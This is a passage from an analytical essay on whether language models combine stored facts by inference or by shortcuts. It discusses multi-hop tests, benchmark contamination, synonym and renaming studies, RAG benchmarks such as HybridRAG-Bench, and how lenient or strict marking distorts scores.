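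In the other variation, models had to add two facts, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 91.5% of these right and Opus 4.5 got 85.1%. This matches the results from small networks trained from scratch, which could look up two separate facts at once but did poorly when one lookup needed the result of the other.

Newer models score much higher. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop prompts by hand and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, instructing the models to answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Four of the prompts use the same chain of facts but start at different points. To answer the shortest, a model must identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The longer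 ones describe Belgrade indirectly.

| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The answer is the same in every row, so a direct association between the last part of the question and the answer would have worked equally well each time. But Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, as you would expect if it was working through the steps. The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 attempts at each question.

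However, some of the lower scores may come from guessing. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only seven likely elements, so a model picking one at random would be right about 14% of the time. Astra's 20% on the longest question is only slightly higher, but its scores on the shorter ones are far too high to come from guessing.

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test is small and informal, and Subramani chose its questions partly to explore where Astra would fail. Still, it leaves little doubt that the best models can now combine several stored facts without writing anything down. Opus 4.5 had already nearly closed the gap for well-known facts when it could write out its steps. The gap remains mainly for long chains answered without written steps. Astra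 also failed every time at a small code-breaking puzzle.

Astra reportedly reuses some of its layers, like the looped networks that learned to combine isolated facts. Subramani suspects that this explains its improvement, since each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact stored in an early layer. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Raschka points out that repeated layers add computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model could have the same effect. A test would need two models that differ only in whether they reuse their layers.

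### What chain of thought adds

Writing out the steps breaks a question into easier ones, and it also seems to help models recall single facts. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that models could not recall directly.

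The compositionality gap treats each fact as either known or unknown, but a model may recall Mozart's age when asked directly and fail to recall it as part of a larger question. The measure would count this failure of recall as a failure to combine facts. The comparison can be even less fair if the tester lets the model reason about the single facts but not about the combined question.

Latent reasoning and chain of thought can also work together. Allen-Zhu notes that a model that takes two hops internally for each step it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text as a model that takes one.

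Chain of thought is less effective when the difficulty is in reading facts rather than recalling them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models a two-hop question and two documents, one that identified the bridge entity and one that contained the answer. In one example, the first document identifies Shirley Temple as the star of a film, and the second gives the government post she held. The researchers discarded every question that one of their models could answer with a document missing, to exclude questions answerable from memory or by guessing from one document. They translated the documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese so that the two could be in different languages.

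They also asked each half of the question separately. Gemma-3-27B had answered both halves correctly for up to 18% of the two-hop questions it got wrong. (This differs from the compositionality gap, which would divide by the number of questions with both halves right.) Asking the model to think step by step only partly solved the problem. Supplying the two sub-questions helped much more, raising the average F1 score on these cases from 7.16 to 39.77. Evidently, the model could use the documents better when it didn't have to divide up the question itself.

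### Familiar conclusions

In the Johansson example, the association happens to give the right answer, so tests in which it gives the wrong one are more revealing. In 2023 Nick McKenna and colleagues asked language models whether a conclusion followed from a premise. The models were more likely to say yes when the conclusion was a statement familiar from their training, even if the premise did not support it.

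"Jeremy telephoned Justin" does not imply "Jeremy is Justin's father", but a model trained on many texts about the Biebers might accept the inference because the conclusion appeared in those texts. McKenna and colleagues found that names helped trigger this kind of error. It differs from BERT's tendency to guess a person's language from the sound of their name, because here the model has learned the fact but misuses it to judge whether one sentence implies another.

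The models in that study are several generations old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. But the same tendency would raise scores on many ordinary benchmarks, where the conclusion is nearly always true. A model could then answer correctly without using the premises, and nobody could tell this from its score.

### Overlap with pretraining text

In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) examined more broadly whether models do better on tests whose wording resembles their pretraining text. They could measure this because they chose models with public training data, two OLMo and two Pythia models with between one and seven billion parameters.

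They split each test item into overlapping runs of seven tokens and counted how often each run occurred in the pretraining text. Each run got a score from 1 for the rarest tenth to 10 for the most common. The popularity of an item x is the average of these scores:

IPS(x) = sum of the scores of its runs ÷ number of runs.

Where a model had to choose between two answers, they calculated how much more popular the correct one was:

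advantage = (IPS_correct − IPS_wrong) ÷ IPS_correct.

If the correct option scores 6 and the wrong one 3, the advantage is 0.5. Models generally did better on the half of the items with higher popularity. The difference was as large as 20% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but small on tests of grammar.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, most of them rarer than the originals. The right answer stayed the same. These are the accuracies in percent for the larger model of each family:

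| Test | OLMo 7B, original | OLMo 7B, synonyms | Pythia 6.9B, original | Pythia 6.9B, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a story passage) | 70.8 | 54.0 | 67.1 | 48.9 |
| PIQA (physical knowledge) | 79.2 | 64.6 | 75.2 | 62.6 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.1 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 56.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 89.7 | 76.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 |

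On COPA, where models choose between two options, Pythia's accuracy fell most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger Pythia model lost more accuracy than the smaller one on the first three tests.

These large drops make it hard to argue that the models relied on meaning alone, but some of the loss probably comes from awkward sentences. The synonyms came from WordNet, and two words that share a dictionary meaning may not both sound natural in a given sentence. Ruzzetti and colleagues used another language model to compare a sample of the sentences. It classified about 95% as having kept their meaning, but it did not rate how natural they were. The grammar results also suggest that awkward wording lowered accuracy. Whether a verb agrees with its subject doesn't depend on which synonym is used, yet accuracy there fell by almost as many points as on PIQA.

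Ruzzetti and colleagues checked whether the models had simply memorised the test questions. They gave each model the first half of a test item and measured how well it reproduced the second half word for word. They also used two standard methods of detecting whether a text was in the training data. None of these measures predicted which questions a model would get right any better than assuming that it was always right. The models had therefore learned something from common phrases that was less specific than a memory of the test but less general than an understanding of its meaning.

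None of the eight tests involves recalling a relational fact, and the models are small. There is weak evidence of a similar effect in a larger model. In the early 2026 tests of multi-hop questions, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% when the questions were limited to better-known facts, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53% on the same questions.

### Two routes inside one model

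If a model infers an answer step by step, the bridge entity should appear inside the network before the answer does. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the same sort of readout that Zhang and colleagues had used on their small network. In Llama 3, the readout ranked possible next words after each layer. They looked only at questions for which the model knew both single facts.

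For some tasks, the intermediate answer was easy to see. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite usually rose to the top of the ranking before the Spanish one did. But the same model handled another task with the same logical form differently. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared clearly, even though the model gave the right year.

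Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this using the bridge entity's best reciprocal rank in any layer. The scores split into two groups, with 82% of the examples either below 0.1 (the bridge never ranked in the top ten) or at least 0.5 (it ranked first or second). Questions with a visible bridge were not much more likely to be answered correctly. Across tasks, the presence of the bridge explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

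The direct route seems to depend on how the model represents the words. Each word enters the network as an embedding, and each possible answer has a similar list of numbers at the output. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed list t to the input would give roughly the right output for every question in a task:

output(answer) ≈ input(question word) + t.

They estimated t from 100 examples and tested it on the others. Tasks where this worked better showed less sign of a bridge, and the fit explained 65% of the variation between tasks. That figure comes from only 12 tasks, but four other models gave similar results.

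A direct route may use a memorised association or a more general rule. For example, a film's title may hint at the decade in which it came out, which narrows down when the director was born. A rule that works for films outside the 100 examples is a kind of generalisation, even if it skips the director. But it is not the inference the question was designed to test, and it would give the wrong answer for a film by an unusually old or young director.

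The model may also have used a bridge entity that the readout missed, because the readout detects only what is already in a form close to the output vocabulary. However, a second readout method and an experiment that altered the internal states supported the same division. Finding a bridge entity doesn't prove that the model used it, either. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of large models in which the entity was present but the higher layers often didn't use it. For some questions with up to four hops, researchers could read the final answer in an earlier layer than the bridge entities, which is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of steps.

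A model's answers to sub-questions are also an unreliable guide to how it answers the whole question. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, when everything was in English, Gemma-3-27B could not answer the first half of the question, such as who starred in the film, in 7% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. The share rose to 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language.

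To check whether the model had skipped the first step, Meng and colleagues removed the words of each document and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The first document, about the bridge entity, accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and usually for more when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. Adding other documents on similar topics also lowered the model's scores sharply. The model therefore used the first document even when it failed the first sub-question.

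### Why popularity does not prove a shortcut

Models do better on famous people and common phrases. Following word associations could explain this, but so could inference, because a model must know the premises before it can combine them, and it is more likely to know them for popular subjects.

Suppose a model never uses shortcuts. For famous people it recalls each of the two necessary facts 95% of the time, and for obscure people 60%. When it has both facts, it combines them correctly in 80% of cases, whoever they are about. Its accuracy is then

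famous: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.72

obscure: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.29.

The score for famous people is two and a half times as high as the score for the other group, although the model reasons equally well about both and has never used an association between the question and the answer.

The compositionality gap removes much of this difference by counting only questions for which the model knows both facts. Some of the difference remains if a model recalls famous facts more reliably in the middle of a longer question. Counting how often the first entity and the answer appear together has a similar problem, because texts that mention both will often mention the bridge entity too, and may give the model practice in combining the two facts. Such texts could teach either the shortcut or the inference.

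Editing one fact in the model is a better test than counting words. If the edit changes Johansson's year of birth to 1988, a model that infers the Olympic host from her birth year should switch its answer to South Korea, while one that relies on her association with the United States should not. An edit to the second fact, the host of the 1988 Games, is harder to interpret. The small networks trained from scratch stored a separate copy of such facts in their upper layers, and an edit that missed that copy would leave the answer unchanged even if the model had inferred it.

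## What a benchmark score can say about generalisation

Editing a fact inside a model requires access to its weights, but most people who compare models have only the published scores. Those scores are weaker evidence of inference when a model could answer more of the questions without inferring anything.

### One total from two kinds of question

Call a question direct if the model's training text or the supplied context states the answer, and indirect if the model has to infer it. If d is the share of direct questions, then

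score = d × A_direct + (1 − d) × A_indirect

where A_direct and A_indirect are the model's accuracies on the two kinds.

Suppose that 80% of the questions are direct. Model A answers 95% of the direct questions correctly and 10% of the indirect ones. Model B answers 80% and 70%. Their scores are

Model A: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

Model B: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.78.

A and B get the same score, although B infers answers seven times as often. If only 20% of the test questions were direct, A would score 27% and B 72% with the same accuracies.

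A score of 78% on the original test is in fact compatible with any indirect accuracy at all. A model could reach it with no indirect answers right, if it got 97.5% of the direct ones, or with all of them right, if it got 72.5%. Higher scores are more informative. To score 90%, even a model that never misses a direct question must get half of the indirect ones. In general,

A_indirect ≥ (score − d) ÷ (1 − d),

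so the total guarantees some success on indirect questions only when it exceeds the share of direct ones.

Reporting the two accuracies separately would distinguish A from B, but it requires a larger test. If only 20 of 100 questions are indirect, an accuracy of 70% on them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The share d also varies between models, because one model's training text may state a fact that another's leaves out. Even a correct label describes only what evidence was available, not whether the model used it.

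### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can build a general case against benchmarks from this:

1. Many test questions allow shortcuts.
2. Models use those shortcuts.
3. The score does not separate answers that came from shortcuts from answers that came from inference.
4. So the score does not measure generalisation.

The argument concerns what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One sign of construct validity is that scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of different abilities. A supposed test of inference that mostly measures recall would fail that check.

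There is good evidence that many questions allow shortcuts. Audits found shortcuts in older datasets, and the problem persists. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 questions meant to require several documents, without giving it any. It correctly answered 50% of the questions from HotpotQA, 63% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 75% from QASC. QASC is multiple-choice, so some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Some correct answers in all three sets may also have come from combining remembered facts, which is extrapolation rather than a shortcut.

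Whether models use the shortcuts is harder to establish. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models without retrieval on questions about films and sport written in March 2024. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, accuracy was 3.8% for the model with training data up to June 2023, 11.6% for the one with data up to October 2023, and 27.4% for the one with data up to mid-2024, which was less than half the size of the others. Better reasoning could explain some of this sevenfold rise, but hardly all of it, so the newest model must have remembered many of these facts.

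Evidence that models remember test questions is weaker than evidence that they remember facts. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four general benchmarks. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions did 18.7 percentage points better on the original wording, after a correction for differences in difficulty. Among 47 public models from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, however, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage on the original wording in two separate checks. The method cannot detect a remembered fact, because a model that remembers who Justin's brother is can use that memory however the question is worded.

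A single total score does not separate the two kinds of answer, as Models A and B show, but a benchmark can separate them by reporting a score for each.

The total reflects both generalisation and recall. In the example, a gain of 10 points in indirect accuracy raises the total by 2 points, while the same gain in direct accuracy raises it by 8, so a small difference in recall can easily hide the effect of better inference. The total fails to measure generalisation at all only when practically every question is direct. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that scores have some value, but that how much depends on a benchmark's age, its exposure and its mix of difficulty.

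### Lookup and background knowledge

Lookup is useful to most users, though the sceptic's argument treats it as a kind of cheating. Someone who asks a RAG system who Justin's brother is wants the right name, even if the system gets it by finding one triple among 20 million. If 80% of users' questions have a stated answer, the score of 78% is a fair estimate of how often either model will help them. It would be a misleading forecast for questions about a family that nobody has written about.

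Background knowledge is also a legitimate basis for inference. The questions about vegans and Brandade would be impossible to answer without it. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training data ended. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings where the study detected an effect.

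That figure slightly overstates the model's ability. Because null results were left out, a program that always predicted a significant effect would only have to guess the direction, and random guesses would be right about half the time. Researchers also tend to study effects they have reason to expect. A model's statements about its own knowledge are weak evidence too. Still, it seems wrong to dismiss all of these predictions as contamination. A doctor who expects a new drug to lower blood pressure because similar drugs do is making a probable inference, and a test that excluded such inferences would measure a rather artificial ability.

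### When the altered test is harder

Researchers often replace a suspect benchmark with an altered version and attribute the fall in scores to shortcuts that no longer work. Liu and colleagues did this with a program called SeedRG, which replaces the entities in a question and its documents with invented ones of the same type. It discards any new question that a model can answer without the documents. The table gives percentage accuracy on HotpotQA.

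| Model | No documents, original | No documents, renamed | Right documents, original | Right documents, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 13.5 | 93.2 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 4.1 | 81.1 | 51.4 |

The renaming removed nearly all of what GPT-5 could answer from memory, as intended. But its accuracy with the right documents also fell by about half, and losing memorised answers can't explain all of that drop. Out of every 100 original questions, GPT-5 answered 50 without documents and about 84 with them, so the documents must have helped it answer at least 34 of the other 50, or 68%. If renaming had only removed memorised answers, we would expect it to score somewhere near 68% on the new questions with documents, but it scored 43%.

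The rest of the loss may come from the rewriting, which was done by a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues checked that the chains of facts kept their structure, but the questions could still have become ambiguous or awkward to read. The samples are also small, with only 74 questions from HotpotQA. Gu and colleagues renamed entities more carefully, and their models read about the invented world as well as the real one.

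Paraphrasing carries the same risk. HellaSwag is a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing its questions lowered the scores of even uncontaminated models by about 21 percentage points. Without their correction, every model would have looked badly contaminated.

Models with high benchmark scores struggled with the invented-language tasks in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). The paper considers the objection that these tasks might test some other ability, but finds it less plausible than the explanation that many benchmarks never established that success requires reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true, and a low score on the altered task cannot show how much each contributes. Testing models that have no relevant memories, as Xiao and Cheng did, at least gives an estimate of how much harder the alteration makes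 the task.

### Whether the ranking survives

People mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, so inflated scores matter less if the ranking stays the same, as it does when every model gains about the same amount from leaked questions. For general-purpose models, the ranking often does stay the same. Xiao and Cheng ranked the 47 public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

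Contamination can still change how models rank if it helps some more than others. A model deliberately trained on questions from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell 17 places when the questions were replaced with paraphrases. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of one model with seven billion parameters. The version trained on about 14,000 examples, including three copies of six whole benchmarks, scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on 15,000 clean examples. On two of the six benchmarks, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

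Rankings of RAG systems seem less secure, because the systems search in different ways and a missing statement can lower one system's score far more than another's. StructGPT, for example, fell from first place on BRINK in the scores that El Khatib and Difallah collected. Liu and colleagues found that four retrieval methods used with GPT-5 scored within 2.7 points (two questions) of each other on the original HotpotQA questions, but up to 17.6 points apart on the renamed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, the spread was 9.4 points before renaming and 10.8 after, so differences between methods can also show up on the original questions.

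### A benchmark of what retrieval adds

Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench to find out how much a retrieval system contributes beyond the language model inside it. They collected recent scientific papers on reinforcement learning, on governance and policy, and on bioinformatics. A program turned each collection into a knowledge graph and picked paths through it. A language model then wrote a question and answer from each path and the passages that supported it. This produced 2,869 questions, and other language models judged the answers.

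The questions come in six types. Some single-hop questions add a condition, such as a date. The difficult multi-hop questions pass through entities with many links, which gives a system more chances to go wrong. Counterfactual questions change one element of a path and ask how the outcome would differ. Open-ended questions ask for a short explanation.

Seven models answered without retrieval and then with various retrieval systems. Without retrieval, they scored between about 20% and 44% when prompted for a plain answer. Ordinary text retrieval usually helped a great deal. On the reinforcement learning papers, for example, it raised Qwen2.5-72B from 27.1% to 50.4%. The gain is smaller against a fairer baseline, because the same model scored 35.3% without documents when it could write out its reasoning.

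Text retrieval seemed to make the system slightly worse with DeepSeek V3.2 on the governance papers, an exception that shows why totals are a poor guide. The table gives percentage accuracy by question type. EvoReasoner, in the last column, searches both the graph and the text.

| Type of question | Questions | No retrieval | Text retrieval | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 238 | 33.7 | 47.7 | 81.4 |
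| Single-hop with a condition | 128 | 38.8 | 69.5 | 79.4 |
| Multi-hop | 149 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 62.2 |
| Difficult multi-hop | 166 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 63.1 |
| Counterfactual | 173 | 85.8 | 11.9 | 47.6 |
| Open-ended | 112 | 50.2 | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| All | 966 | 43.6 | 41.8 | 69.2 |

Text retrieval improved performance on four types of question, made no difference on the difficult multi-hop questions, and greatly reduced performance on the counterfactual ones. Without the counterfactual questions, retrieval would have raised the score from about 34% to 48%.

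The counterfactual questions seem to measure something else. Their reference answers had to be cautious and avoid unsupported claims, so a model could pass by reasoning sensibly about the hypothetical change, with or without the papers. Lin and colleagues noticed that models given only an entity's immediate neighbours in the graph often replied that they did not know. Text retrieval may have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, a model answered 86% of these questions with no documents, so they cannot show that it needs documents.

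Lin and colleagues assume that every fact in the benchmark is newer than the models' training data. This is doubtful, since DeepSeek answered a third of the single-hop questions without retrieval. New papers repeat many old facts, and some answers are easy to guess. Three human annotators checked 300 of the questions and judged 96% of them answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct, so even a perfect system would lose some points.

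EvoReasoner's large lead also calls for some caution. Several of the same researchers developed both EvoReasoner and the program that built the benchmark's graphs, so the graphs may suit it better than they suit its rivals.

The difference between the columns measures the value of the whole system, rather than how much reasoning retrieval adds, which is the question in the paper's title. The rise from 33.7% to 81.4% on single-hop questions comes mainly from better lookup. The multi-hop rows come closer to measuring inference, and the annotators confirmed that the multi-hop questions they saw needed several steps. But the benchmark does not remove direct statements, so another paper in the collection might state a conclusion that the system was supposed to infer.

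### What each remedy identifies

No single change to a benchmark separates all the ways of reaching an answer. Each of the four common remedies controls for something different.

| Remedy | What it identifies | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without any context | Questions the model can answer from its weights | Memory, guessing and latent reasoning |
| Use facts dated after training | Answers the model is unlikely to have memorised | Lookup, prediction and inference |
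| Ask with and without the direct statement | How much a system depends on that statement | Failure to search and failure to infer, as well as memory if the names are real |
| Split scores by route or stage | Where a system succeeds or fails | The available route and the one the model took |

The easiest check is to ask the questions without context. Liu and colleagues define a benchmark's usefulness for testing retrieval as accuracy with the right documents minus accuracy with none. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, that is 83.8 − 50.0, or 33.8 points. The subtraction can hide losses, because documents may also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *RAGStress* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading documents pushed systems below their score without retrieval. Comparing answers question by question is therefore better than subtracting totals. One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks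 a fact, so Liu and colleagues asked each new question three times.

Testing models on recent facts addresses memorisation more directly, but these facts take a lot of work to collect and soon go out of date. Li and colleagues started with 404,019 medical records from July to September 2026 and produced 25 usable tasks. They excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier versions had already appeared, and they filtered out findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question. Even so, eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without any data. With data and tools, they passed between 56% and 95%, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 51% to 95%. The tasks will stop being new to models once training data extends past September 2026.

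The method also depends on knowing when a model's training data ends. Qwen3 has no official public cutoff date, according to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Even a published date may not cover later rounds of training.

Paired questions, such as those in BRINK, avoid differences in difficulty between two sets of questions. But paired questions test inference only if the remaining facts still support the answer, as the problems with *MissDiag* showed.

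Scoring each stage of a system separately helps explain why it failed. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that many "multi-hop" questions require only finding several facts in turn, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. Their benchmark separates fact retrieval from complex reasoning, summarising and creative writing, and gives separate scores for the graph, the retrieved material and the final answer. These scores can reveal that a system retrieved the right facts but still answered wrongly, though when the answer is right, they don't reveal whether the model used those facts or already knew the answer.

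Combining remedies is more informative than using any one alone. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions about families under three conditions. It gets 30 right with no context, 55 with only the parent and child triples, and 90 when the context also states the answer. At least 25 correct answers then depended on the triples, and at least 35 more on the direct statement. The 25 are good candidates for inference, but the triples also supply names, and a model could guess that Jaxon is the brother because no other name is given. A fourth run, with triples that mention the same people but do not support the answer, would test for this. If the score falls back to 30, the names alone did not help.

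### Lenient marking

All of these comparisons assume that the marking is right. Lenient marking inflates scores in a way that has nothing to do with memory or missing evidence, and it can do so on a perfectly clean test. If a is a model's true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the marker rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f.

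Suppose a lenient marker accepts every right answer but also 20% of wrong ones. Model A's measured accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on direct questions and from 10% to 28% on indirect questions. The increase is larger on indirect questions because the model gets more of them wrong, which gives the marker more wrong answers to accept. Lenient marking therefore especially distorts tests of inference, and scoring direct and indirect questions separately does not correct this.

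Written reasoning makes the problem worse if the marker only looks for the right name somewhere in the output. A model that considers Jaxon and then settles on somebody else would still be marked correct. *MemLens* (2026) warns of this inflation. A language model acting as judge can be lenient in other ways. In *Interpretable Question Answering with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the judge checked whether the right answer was among a system's top five candidates, and was told to accept generalisations and partial matches. The resulting accuracy is closer to Hits@5 than to the share of questions the system answered correctly.

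Strict marking, by contrast, can reject correct answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a set of model answers in which 669 matched the reference exactly and a language-model judge accepted another 2,887. Exact matching would have missed more than four fifths of the answers the judge considered right, and human checkers found the judge highly accurate.

The choice of marker doesn't always change the score much. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) reports 86.6% by name matching and 86.8% by a language-model judge on one set of knowledge-graph questions, and 73.6% and 74.2% on another. Close totals could still result from errors that cancel out, so the safest check is to read a sample of the answers on which the two markers disagree.
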